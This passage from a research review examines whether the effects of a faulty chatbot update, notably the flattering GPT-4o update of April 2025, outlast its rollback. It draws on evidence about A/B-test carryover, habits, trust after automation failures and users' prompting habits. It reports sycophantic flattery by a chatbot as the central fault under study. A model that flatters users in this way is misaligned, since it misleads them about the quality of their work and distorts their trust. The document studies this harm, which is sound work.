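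Most of the learned effects at LinkedIn, however, were still growing after three months. Daily users settled into a new pattern quickly, while members who had not visited in the month before took much longer, presumably because they learned only a little from each visit. Recovery may also be faster for frequent users. Someone who uses a chatbot every day would soon notice that the restored version no longer flatters, while an occasional user might go on expecting flattery for months. This is a guess, because Yan and colleagues measured only how the effects built up.

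Google acted on its findings at some cost to its immediate revenue. In 2011, it changed its ad auction to give more weight to how satisfied users were after clicking an ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and says this benefited both users and the business. Short A/B tests might have supported showing more ads, because they end before users learn to ignore the ads.

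### Lost cookies and lost users

All these results depend on recognizing the same people weeks later. Websites often do this with a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. Someone who deletes it looks like a new user and may be assigned to either group. As this mixes exposed and unexposed people, the measured gap between the groups shrinks, even if nobody's behavior has changed. This could explain some of the apparent washout at Bing. Mixing would also have tended to hide the bug's three-month effect, which makes that result more impressive.

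Cookie-based measurements could also err in the other direction if the cookies that survive for months belong to unusual people and the treatment affects which ones survive. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect such a bias to track ad quality, yet quality reliably predicted the size and direction of their effects. Larger treatments also had larger effects, and checks where no effect was expected showed none. This is a good answer for Google's ads, but a company studying something else would have to repeat the checks. The problem mostly disappears when people log in. LinkedIn tracked member accounts, and a chatbot company could do the same with its registered users.

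Even when users log in, a company can miss lasting effects if it measures only the people who still visit. Suppose 1,000 people use a faulty chatbot and 1,000 comparable people use the old one, all for five sessions a week. The fault drives 100 people away for good, and the other 900 carry on as before. Averaged over the people who still visit, both groups have five sessions, and the rollback looks like a complete success. Averaged over everyone originally assigned, the exposed group has 4.5 sessions, a loss of 10%. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the second calculation, which enters a zero for anyone who does not appear. This works for counts of visits or clicks but not for trust, because a person who has left still has an opinion of the product, and it is unlikely to be zero.

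Sadeghi and colleagues also caution against comparing users by how many days they have spent with a change, since the users with the most days are probably the most loyal. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn that unstable cookies, the loss of users and other selection effects can outweigh the true difference in a long experiment. The exact washout times are therefore less certain than the finding that carryover exists.

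### Visits and clicks as evidence of trust

A fault can improve the metrics used to judge an experiment. When a bug in one Bing experiment produced very poor search results, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the ads looked better next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that Bing should not judge experiments by queries or revenue alone.

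In a similar case, Microsoft ran an experiment on its news homepage, msn.com, that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people were clicking because they expected the old destination, and stopped when they learned that the button had changed. Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying them further.

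Sessions per user is a better measure, but it would be ambiguous for a flattering chatbot. In OpenAI's test, people given the April update were more likely to come back daily. If they had also visited more often than the comparison group after the rollback, they might have been satisfied, dependent on the chatbot's approval, or looking for the version they missed. Session counts also don't measure whether people believe the answers, since someone who checks every claim can visit as often as someone who accepts them all.

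These objections limit what the logs can show, but the logs are still useful. Returning to a product or abandoning it has consequences for the user, and people often behave differently from what they say in a survey. Product experiments record this behavior for hundreds of thousands of people who don't have to remember or explain it, and random assignment makes the cause much clearer than it is in protest posts or lawsuits. If exposed users still stay away three months after a repair, the repair has not undone everything, whatever their reasons. But a return to normal visits doesn't show that the repair undid everything, because users' beliefs and checking habits may not have recovered.

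### Habits after the payments stopped

Even a lasting drop in visits may reflect a lost habit rather than distrust, as an experiment on smartphone use suggests. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen quarter could earn money by cutting their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They received $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average over three weeks, or $2.50 per hour saved. The app kept recording for six weeks after the payments stopped.

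| Period | Reduction compared with people not offered the payment | Share of the initial reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks with payment | 56 minutes a day | 100% |
| Next three weeks | 19 minutes a day | 34% |
| Three weeks after that | 12 minutes a day | 21% |

Nothing about the social media apps had changed, and nobody had been given a reason to distrust them. Allcott and colleagues attribute the persistence to habit. In their model, each person has a stock of habit, s, that depends on past use, x:

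s in the next period = ρ × (s now + x now)

The number ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much of the habit survives from one period to the next. When people use an app less, they add less to the habit stock, which weakens their desire to use the app later. A temporary reduction in use therefore has an effect that outlasts its cause but gradually fades. If the effect kept shrinking at the rate observed between the last two periods, about 5 minutes a day would remain in the fourth three-week period after the payments, though this extrapolation rests on only two measurements.

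The experiment avoids several weaknesses of the product studies. A phone app recorded use directly, without relying on cookies, and only 5.6% of participants dropped out after learning which group they were in, at similar rates across groups. But the sample was limited to volunteers with Android phones in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. The app could not track use on computers or tablets, although participants reported using the same services less on those devices too. The last survey came just as the payments ended, so the experiment has usage records for the period afterward but no survey answers about well-being or addiction.

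Before the payments began, participants predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, and their predictions were close to what happened. But they knew about the payments in advance and had chosen to take part, whereas users of a faulty chatbot get no warning and would have to judge its effect on them after it had begun.

Habits may also respond differently to better and worse experiences. Lin (2024) reports an experiment that asked some people without an ad blocker to install one and some people with one to remove it. After the experiment ended, both groups were more likely than their comparison groups to keep the new arrangement, but the effect was larger among those who had installed a blocker. Inertia alone might be expected to produce similar effects in both groups, so people seem to have held on more firmly to an arrangement they had come to like. By analogy, a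 flattering update could have a stronger lasting effect on users who enjoyed it than on those it irritated.

### Follow-ups of chatbot trials

No company appears to have published an experiment that gave some chatbot users a faulty version, restored the earlier one and kept measuring those users against a comparison group. However, several recent trials followed people after other changes in their access to AI ended.

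The experiment closest in design, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), reversed the usual exposure by having a randomly chosen group give up AI for a time and then resume. Two weeks later, they still reported spending less time with AI than the comparison group, and they were still less lonely. The follow-up survey had 442 participants. The researchers also examined ChatGPT records from before and after for 172 people who had abstained, but these records lack a comparison group, so the randomized evidence on use is self-reported. It suggests that people can keep using chatbots less after an interruption ends, as with social media, and that their feelings can change too.

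By contrast, few people kept using the companion chatbot tested in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). Participants were assigned to either talk to the chatbot or play word games every day. Four weeks after the study, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had continued at all, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. Only six were still using the chatbot. They had used it because the study asked them to, so they may have been less attached to it than people who seek out a companion.

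Two other trials measured what people knew or did, not just how much they used a product. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested whether a fact-checking chatbot made people better at telling true claims from false ones. After a week, before they received any new help, none of the groups showed a lasting gain on the pooled measure, and the decline was concentrated among those who had used the chatbot. In the United States, an apparent lasting benefit came from seeing the same claims twice. Reusing questions in the post-period can therefore make familiarity look like learning. The result does not show that a chatbot's bad influence also fades within a week, because a false belief can persist without the practice that a skill needs.

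In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients received a link to a chatbot that expired right after their medical visit. Three to six months later, those given access used outpatient care no more or less than other patients, and their doctors' practice had not changed, but an effect on medical testing remained. The study suggests that a single exposure may have changed what patients asked for at later visits, or that they may have kept consulting other AI tools. The second possibility would also complicate any study of a rollback, because a company can give both groups the same version of its own chatbot but cannot control which other chatbots they have started using.

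## Laboratory studies of trust after a system fails and recovers

Laboratory experiments can measure whether people trust a product as much after a fault as they did before, whereas visit counts only show whether they return to it. Experimenters can measure trust after every answer and decide exactly when the system fails and recovers. Much of this research predates chatbots and began with studies of people supervising industrial machinery.

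### Machines that break and get repaired

In a 1992 experiment, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurization plant over three days and rate their trust in its automation after each trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each of two faults, as Yang, Schemanske and Searle recount in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021).

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of such experiments, distinguishes chronic faults, which persist, from acute ones, after which the machine works as well as it did before. A model fault that is fixed by a rollback is acute in this sense. After an acute fault, trust falls and then recovers, and both take time. The fault's effect on trust is largest right after it occurs and then fades exponentially. Equations describing this pattern accounted for 60 to 86% of the variation in how much operators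 relied on the automation.

Trust may also not return to its earlier level. Lee and See suggest this is partly because operators who have switched to manual control no longer see the automation working. Similarly, anyone who left Bing after the bug would have had little chance to discover that it had been fixed.

In the experiments Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to work around a constant error. Constant flattery may likewise damage trust less than occasional invented facts, because it is easy to discount once a user has recognized it. People also trusted and relied on a system less than its later performance warranted when it started out unreliable and then improved. People who first tried a chatbot during a faulty week may therefore regain trust more slowly than those who had already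 used it for a year.

### Algorithm aversion

Even a system that works as intended can lose users when they see it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money from either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first, 361 participants predicted how well business students had done in their program. Some first saw the model's results on 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. All then chose whose forecasts would determine their pay for the next ten students.

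The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies, and its errors were about half as large as theirs in the two studies about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. In the first study, their confidence in the model averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts. Seeing a human make larger errors had no consistent effect on confidence in the human. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model outperform the human, and even they chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform.

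A restored chatbot still makes ordinary mistakes, and a user who is already suspicious may take them as proof that nothing has changed. Dietvorst and colleagues measured the choice right after people saw the errors, so their studies do not show how long the aversion lasts. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports a more gradual pattern. Trust generally rose as people saw that the AI was accurate. When following the AI left them worse off than using their own judgment would have, their trust dropped on the next task and their next prediction tended to be worse.

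These findings seem to conflict with the experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which most people still ended up with the assistant's answer after it had misled them four times. The results may differ because the users had different alternatives to relying on the system. Lee and See report that people tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In one study of a navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. After a bad update, a programmer might therefore stop asking a chatbot for code they could write themselves but keep asking it about tax law.

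### A betting game with a temporary fault

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a rollback. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions were invented, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the truth. Across nine groups, 297 people made almost 18,000 bets.

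In its normal mode, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was a useful guide, ranging from 45 to 85% for right answers and from 20 to 55% for wrong ones. A control group of 39 people saw only this mode. Another group of 30 saw ten questions in normal mode, then five that the AI got wrong with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more in normal mode, as if someone had silently rolled the system back.

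Seeing five bad answers from the AI had a lasting negative effect on participants. They bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and correctly judged the AI's answers 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the control group. After the fault, they earned 4.0 cents per question, while the control group earned 5.2 cents. Another group, which saw five correct answers given with low confidence, earned 4.2 cents per question.

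Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, up to question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
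| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

The groups with five or more wrong answers got better at judging when to believe the AI later in the game, but they hardly raised their bets and still staked less money. In the group with five wrong answers, the residual effect on bets showed no sign of fading: it was −1.2 cents up to question 40 and −1.5 cents afterward.

Bets fell about as much after five wrong answers as after nine, which suggests that fixing a fault quickly may not preserve much trust once users have seen several failures. A quick fix could still limit the practical damage, because earnings per question kept falling, from 4.0 cents with five wrong answers to 2.9 with nine. Most groups had about 30 people, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. The drop in bets after a single wrong answer was not statistically significant.

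A bet is an imperfect measure of trust. Participants could bet 10 cents that the AI was wrong, so a low bet may mean that they felt they could no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones. The game also took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues think that longer gaps between uses might dampen the distrust, though the effects of the bug at Bing lasted for months. The simulated AI was wrong 30% of the time even when working normally, and people might regain trust faster in a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes.

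Two further groups saw a mix of trivia and mathematics questions, and the fault affected only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. By contrast, Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A chatbot is probably closer to the betting game, because people use the same product for every subject. An update that worsened only its medical answers could therefore also make people rely less on its help with spreadsheets.

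### Early and late errors

The timing of an error determines how much good performance people see afterward. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a classifier that labeled 14 images. For most participants, it raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last, or one in between. The others saw no errors. Some participants imagined screening for military threats, and others imagined protecting children on social media. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a five-point scale.

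Trust averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, so thirteen correct answers after the error made little difference on average. Severity mattered more among people who saw the error last, whose trust averaged 3.35 after a mild mistake and 2.72 after a severe one. The clear differences were all in the military setting. In the social media setting, one participant whose classifier failed on the first image described it as going from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

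The participants were split into 16 groups of only about 23 people each, so the finer comparisons are uncertain. Still, a user who received terrible advice on the faulty version's last day and then left resembles the participants who saw a severe error on the final image, because neither saw good answers afterward that could rebuild their trust.

### How many good answers make up for a bad one

Yang and colleagues measured how much a single answer from an automated aid changes people's trust in it. They asked 75 people to memorize 150 pictures, then gave them 40 rounds in which they had to pick which of two pictures they had seen before. In each round, participants chose alone, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

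A correct recommendation from the aid raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Trust fell most when people had given up a correct answer on the aid's advice, and it fell less when they ignored the bad advice and got the answer right.

A simple rule can reproduce this asymmetry:

after an answer that the user finds right: new trust = old trust + 1.5

after an answer that the user finds wrong: new trust = old trust − 4.5

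The numbers are illustrative but lie within the ranges that Yang and colleagues found. With these numbers, three good answers make up for one bad one, so trust rises over time only if more than 75% of the answers seem right.

A restored model still makes some mistakes, so recovery takes longer than this ratio suggests. Take again the assistant whose accuracy drops from 90 to 60% after an update, and a user who notices every mistake:

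average change per answer, faulty version = (0.6 × 1.5) − (0.4 × 4.5) = −0.9

average change per answer, restored version = (0.9 × 1.5) − (0.1 × 4.5) = +0.9

Trust falls by 18 points after 20 answers from the faulty version. It takes another 20 answers from the restored version to raise trust by the same amount, compared with 12 from a version that never erred.

Recovery may take many more days than the loss. Someone who asks ten questions a day would lose the 18 points in two days. If they then asked only two a day because of distrust, they would need ten days to recover, and if they stopped using the assistant, they would not recover. Lee and See describe this problem in operators who switch to manual control.

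The rule overestimates trust near the top of the scale. A user who started at 70 would pass 100 after 40 answers from an aid that is right 90% of the time. In the experiment, trust in such an aid ended at an average of 82, so the gains must shrink as trust rises. The rule also counts every mistake equally, but Freel and colleagues found that a severe mistake can outweigh a long run of correct answers.

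### Apologies, explanations and visible improvement

Companies often apologize after a fault, and chatbots apologize for their own errors. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, reports that restoring trust is the most common goal in research on such apologies. It also describes a theory by Pak and Rovira that an emotional appeal with little information does less to repair trust in the long term because it gives the recipient little to think about.

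In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), users generally preferred apologies that explained the error over routine or empathic ones. The study had no group without an apology, so it can't show whether apologizing helped. When users commented on an error in which the chatbot had made something up, they said in about 20% of responses that their future trust would depend on how the AI performed, and they expressed distrust in 18%.

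Users have good reason to wait for better answers, because a chatbot's apology is a weak sign that it has changed its position. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when a user disagrees with them. The models kept their original claim in 58.7% of the replies that contained an apology and 68.1% of those that did not.

Explanations affect trust more directly, but they can raise it too much. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with an automated aid. Students who saw the aid make mistakes distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted. A company that explains its fault well may therefore regain more trust than the restored version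 warrants.

Trust after an error also depends on who corrects it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly bot that made a false claim about nutrition or sleep. Later in the session, the bot itself, a web page or a second chatbot presented as an expert corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally, but trust in the first bot averaged 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 after the web page and 4.79 after the expert. Corrections that reduce a false belief equally can therefore differ in their effect on trust. Sen and Lee did not measure trust before the error, so the higher score doesn't show that self-correction fully restored it. Participants had also known the bot for only about 15 minutes.

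Apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at repairing trust as a robot's failures accumulate, and a broken promise damages trust more than a simpler repair attempt that fails, according to research summarized in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). In another experiment with repeated failures, none of the usual strategies brought trust back to its earlier level. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover. A similar problem could arise when a rollback restores a version with a milder form of the same fault, as the GPT-4o rollback did. Users who had read that the flattery was fixed might take the next excessive compliment as a broken promise.

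Visible improvement seems to repair trust better than words do. Sen and Lee cite an experiment in which people trusted a robot more than they had at the start after it demonstrated an update to its behavior. A rollback also improves behavior, but it can repair trust this way only if users notice.

### Failures that users do not notice

In all the experiments described so far that measured lost trust, people could tell when the system had failed. Yang, Dhuliawala and Dietvorst and their colleagues revealed the outcomes, and participants in the image study could see the false alarm for themselves. These experiments are therefore good evidence about models with visible faults. Such models leave users with too little trust, which they regain only when the restored version gives good answers.

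A model that is pleasing but wrong can leave overtrust instead. Someone whose weak business plan receives warm praise may consider the answer good, or even especially helpful. Suppose the user of the faulty assistant above, which gets 40% of its answers wrong, notices only a quarter of the mistakes. Only 10% of the answers then seem wrong to the user. Under the updating rule, trust rises by 0.9 points per answer, just as it would if the assistant were wrong 10% of the time and the user noticed every mistake. A silent rollback gives this user no reason to lower their trust again.

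Users still overtrust the model after a rollback only if the faulty version raised their trust above what the restored version warrants. This is plausible because users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering update's answers, but that preference doesn't show that they trusted the model more.

Overtrust can sustain itself because people who trust a system check it less and so find fewer of its mistakes. Lee and See note that trust in such a system may keep growing despite occasional faults. In one accident they describe, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

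Such complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automation for a person's attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey. In one study that Lee and See cite, people whose only job was to watch the automation caught almost all its failures. In another, participants with several tasks became better at detecting failures after doing the automated task by hand for ten minutes. Many people use a chatbot so that they can attend to something else, which makes them likely to miss its mistakes.

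This research explains how people miss a fault while it is happening but covers much less about what they do after someone silently repairs it, so the evidence on leftover overtrust is mostly indirect. A variant of the betting game could test for leftover overtrust by withholding the right answers during the faulty questions and then returning the AI to normal. If participants exposed to the fault still accepted more wrong answers than the control group after the repair, the fault would have left them overtrusting the AI.

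A user may also discover the fault only after the rollback. Someone who learns in June that ten pieces of praise they received in April were empty would lose 45 points of trust under the updating rule, even though they are now using the restored version. A survey right after the rollback would have shown that they trusted the model too much, but by July it might show that they trust it too little.

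## Studies of prompting habits and of users facing a changed model

People who keep using a chatbot adapt to it. They find wording that works, save standing instructions, give it the tasks it does well, and stop checking the kinds of answers that have always been right. These habits suit the version people were using when they formed them, and a rollback replaces that version without changing the habits.

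### How habits form

Most users settle early on a few ways of asking. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analyzed about 140,000 conversations between 7,955 users and OpenAI's models on a free public site. They separated the task in each opening message from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you". Regular users kept bringing new kinds of tasks, about two in every three conversations, but settled on two to four ways of asking within about five conversations. Those who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This shows that wording can be stable, but it doesn't prove that early choices cause later ones, because some people are more polite to begin with.

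Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found similar stability among about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. The user population changed about three times as much as individuals did, mainly because new users arrived with different habits, which complicates comparisons of prompts from different years. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025 and found a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to implying it. They suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer, but newcomers could have produced some of the shift.

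This stability makes it more likely that long-standing users kept wording their prompts as before during the four days in April 2025 when the chatbot flattered users. People who first tried the chatbot during those days are more at risk, because they may have formed their habits on the faulty version.

### How a more accurate model can make decisions worse

Users also learn when they can accept a system's answers without checking them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which discharged patients will be readmitted, and so to decide who should enter a costly support program. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

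As a hypothetical example of what can go wrong, suppose that among 1,000 patients, the old version makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the new version makes 20, all on elderly ones. The doctor has time to check only one age group and catches 80% of the errors in that group.

| Version in use | Patients the doctor checks | Errors by the AI | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Younger | 50 | 10 |
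| New | Younger, out of habit | 20 | 20 |
| New | Elderly, after relearning | 20 | 4 |
| Old, restored | Elderly, out of habit | 50 | 50 |
| Old, restored | Younger, after relearning again | 50 | 10 |

The update makes the AI better but doubles the number of wrong decisions until the doctor adapts. If the rollback comes before then, the doctor's old habit immediately suits the AI again. Once the doctor has adapted, a rollback leaves them with a habit suited to the newer version, and 50 errors get through, five times as many as before the update.

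Bansal and colleagues borrow the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes an update that still works with older programs. An AI update is compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. Developers can rarely know what each user trusts, so there is also a stricter standard: the new version must get everything right that the old one did. A score measures how close an update comes to this:

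compatibility score = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

The doctor's update scores 930/950, or 98%. Even a high score can therefore conceal a problem if the new errors fall where nobody checks.

Restoring an exact copy of the old model fits everything users learned before the update, but it may not fit what they have learned since. If the withdrawn version was worse in some cases and better in none, people who trusted it will meet no new errors after the rollback, though they may keep checking answers that no longer need checking. But many updates combine a fault with improvements, and users who have come to rely on an improvement will meet unexpected errors when the rollback removes it.

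Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in a game in which online workers judged whether boxes were defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, but this earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation would have earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

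Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for some players. When the update introduced errors in new places, these players did worse than those whose Marvin had not changed, because they had to relearn when to trust it. Their performance later stabilized. When the update introduced no new errors, players did better than those with the unchanged Marvin. Nobody got the original Marvin back, so the game shows that an incompatible update can hurt performance, but not what happens after the update is reversed.

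Incompatible updates may be common. Bansal and colleagues also simulated six updates to simple systems that predict reoffending, unpaid loans or deaths in the hospital. Training on more data improved the system each time, but of the cases the old version got right, the new one got only 40 to 76% right. Modern chatbots are very different, so these percentages don't apply to them.

### Running prompts on a different model

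*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) tested whether prompts adapted to one model still work on another. In the experiment, 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person was randomly assigned DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which, and made at least ten attempts.

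People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than those of people using DALL-E 2, and their images were closer to the target by 0.0164 on a measure of image similarity. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, they got about half of this improvement, so the other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better model.

Running the DALL-E 3 prompts on DALL-E 2 comes closer to a rollback. These prompts did about as well as the ones people had written for DALL-E 2, with a difference of only 0.0020. This suggests that people who return to an older model lose the benefit of their adapted prompts but are no worse off than before. However, the result cannot rule out a modest loss, because the reported p-value of 0.56 implies a margin of error of about 0.007 in either direction, almost as large as the full benefit of adapting the prompts.

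No one in the experiment switched models either, so it compares prompts, not people's reactions to a change. The longer prompts also seem to have mainly added description, which an older model can use or ignore. But a restored model may still follow an instruction written to correct a fault that is now gone.

Zhu and colleagues observed people who changed models. When GPT-4 became available on the site alongside GPT-3.5, 246 users tried it after gaining experience with the older model. Their first messages to GPT-4 differed from their last messages to GPT-3.5 about as much as a new user's early messages differ from one another. Settled habits can therefore loosen when the model changes. But these users chose to try a model they knew was new, whereas a rollback returns users to familiar behavior, possibly without their knowledge.

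### Whether users notice a change

Users may not be able to tell that a model has changed. *What Lies Beneath* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested this with a face recognition system that finds matches for portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight rounds, 252 participants searched for a match using an older or newer model, chosen at random. From the second round on, they judged whether the model was the same as in the previous round.

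Participants were right in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, about what guessing would achieve. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it had not. The older model returned 378 results per search on average and the newer one 20, and participants could see the number of results for both rounds. But the portrait usually changed too, so a different set of results could have come from either the model or the new portrait. Chatbot users have the same difficulty, because they rarely ask the same question twice.

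The model nevertheless affected what participants did. With the newer one, they spent about 17 seconds less on each search, scrolled through 12 fewer results and were more likely to decide that they had found a match. Merely believing that the model had changed made almost no difference. Some behavior may therefore return to normal after a silent rollback because people respond to the answers they get. This is less likely for tasks that people have stopped giving the model, since they won't see its new answers.

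The participants were new to the system, and people who use a chatbot every day might be better at noticing changes. Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of a Civil War photo site to keep diaries while knowingly switching between the two models. The users preferred the newer model for 54 photos, the older one for 27 and using both for 19. But they disagreed about which was better at matching facial features, and some thought the older model was slower, although both took equally long. Users who are told that a model has changed may still be wrong about what changed.

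Experienced users report faults, but their reports can be hard to interpret. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make it less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the assistant worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later. It was one of three changes that reduced quality that spring, each affecting different users at different times. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

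### Instructions and avoided tasks that outlast the fault

A saved instruction can keep affecting a chatbot's answers after the user has forgotten about it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to rate business plans out of 10. A fair rating for a typical plan would be 6, but after a sycophantic update the chatbot gives it a 9. The user saves the instruction "be harsh, do not flatter me", which lowers the ratings by 3 points and makes them fair again. After the rollback, the chatbot would give the plan a 6 without the instruction, but the instruction is still active, so the user sees a 3 and may abandon a decent idea.

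The user might also conclude that the company has overcorrected and blame the restored version for the needless criticism. Deleting the instruction would fix this immediately, but the user would first have to suspect that the instruction was the cause. Real models respond less predictably than this. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored also still flattered people somewhat, so such an instruction would have remained partly useful.

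*Prompt Migration* (2025) concludes from published prompting guides that prompts must be adapted when a model's behavior changes. Businesses that build on AI models can test their prompts after each update, but few individuals would think to do so. Heavy users who have built a prompt into a routine may be the most exposed to such changes. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that heavy users often send variations of the same template.

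The habit of avoiding a task can be just as persistent. Li (2026) argues on theoretical grounds in *When Both Sides Adapt* that people who have learned not to ask a model for something may not ask its successor either, even if the successor does it well. Likewise, someone who stopped asking for feedback on drafts because the faulty version praised everything could miss useful feedback from the restored version.

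### How easily users might readapt

Most prompting habits will probably cause little trouble, because a user who gets an unsuitable answer can rephrase the request at once with almost no effort. Participants in Jahani and colleagues' study adapted to an unfamiliar model in a session of about 22 minutes, mostly by trial and error and without special training. The users who tried GPT-4 began to vary their wording in their first few conversations with it, and players in the Marvin game learned its new weaknesses while they were still playing. People who notice a difference after a rollback may therefore readapt within a few sessions, perhaps well before they trust the product again.

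This argument is strongest for wording that people type anew each time and whose results they can judge, and weaker for the other habits. The Marvin players saw after every round whether they had been right, and the people in the image experiment could compare each attempt with the target. The user with the harsh ratings gets no such feedback, because a 3 looks like an honest opinion of a weak plan. People who have stopped checking the model's answers don't get it either.

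### A study of prompts after a rollback

No published study appears to have followed people's prompts and saved instructions through the rollback of a faulty chatbot. A company with conversation logs could use the post-period method to do this, comparing prompts written after the rollback by users who were randomly given the update with prompts from users who never received it.

The study should follow the same people throughout, because Hicke and Tomlinson's results show that an influx of new users can look like a change in habits. It should also count both conversations and weeks since the rollback, because occasional users have fewer chances to readapt each week.

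The researchers could count how many of the saved instructions users wrote during the exposure were still active after one, four and twelve weeks. They could then rerun a sample of later requests on the restored version, with and without the instruction, and have people rate the answers without knowing which were which. This would show whether a leftover instruction is harmless or makes answers worse.

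Success rates alone would be misleading if a bad experience led users to avoid some tasks. Suppose the restored version succeeds at 90% of routine requests and 70% of difficult ones, the rates Li uses for one model in an example. If half of a group's requests are difficult, its overall success rate is 80%. If the group becomes wary and only one request in ten is difficult, the rate rises to 88%, even though the chatbot is no better and people get less use out of it. The researchers would therefore need to compare what the two groups ask for as well as how well the chatbot answers.

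It would be hardest to measure whether users have stopped making checks they used to make. Logs can show whether someone asks the chatbot for a source or questions an answer, but not whether they look it up elsewhere or read the code before running it. The company could ask a random sample from each group to do a few tasks with errors planted in some of the chatbot's answers, and compare how many errors each group catches.

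Existing data could give a first indication. After GPT-4 arrived, GPT-3.5 remained available on the site Zhu and colleagues studied, so some of the 246 users may have gone back to it. Their messages after returning would show whether they resumed their old wording or kept what they had learned on GPT-4. Unlike users in a rollback, however, they would have chosen to return, and they would have left a model that was generally better, not a faulty one.

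## Experiments that take away a biased or over-helpful assistant

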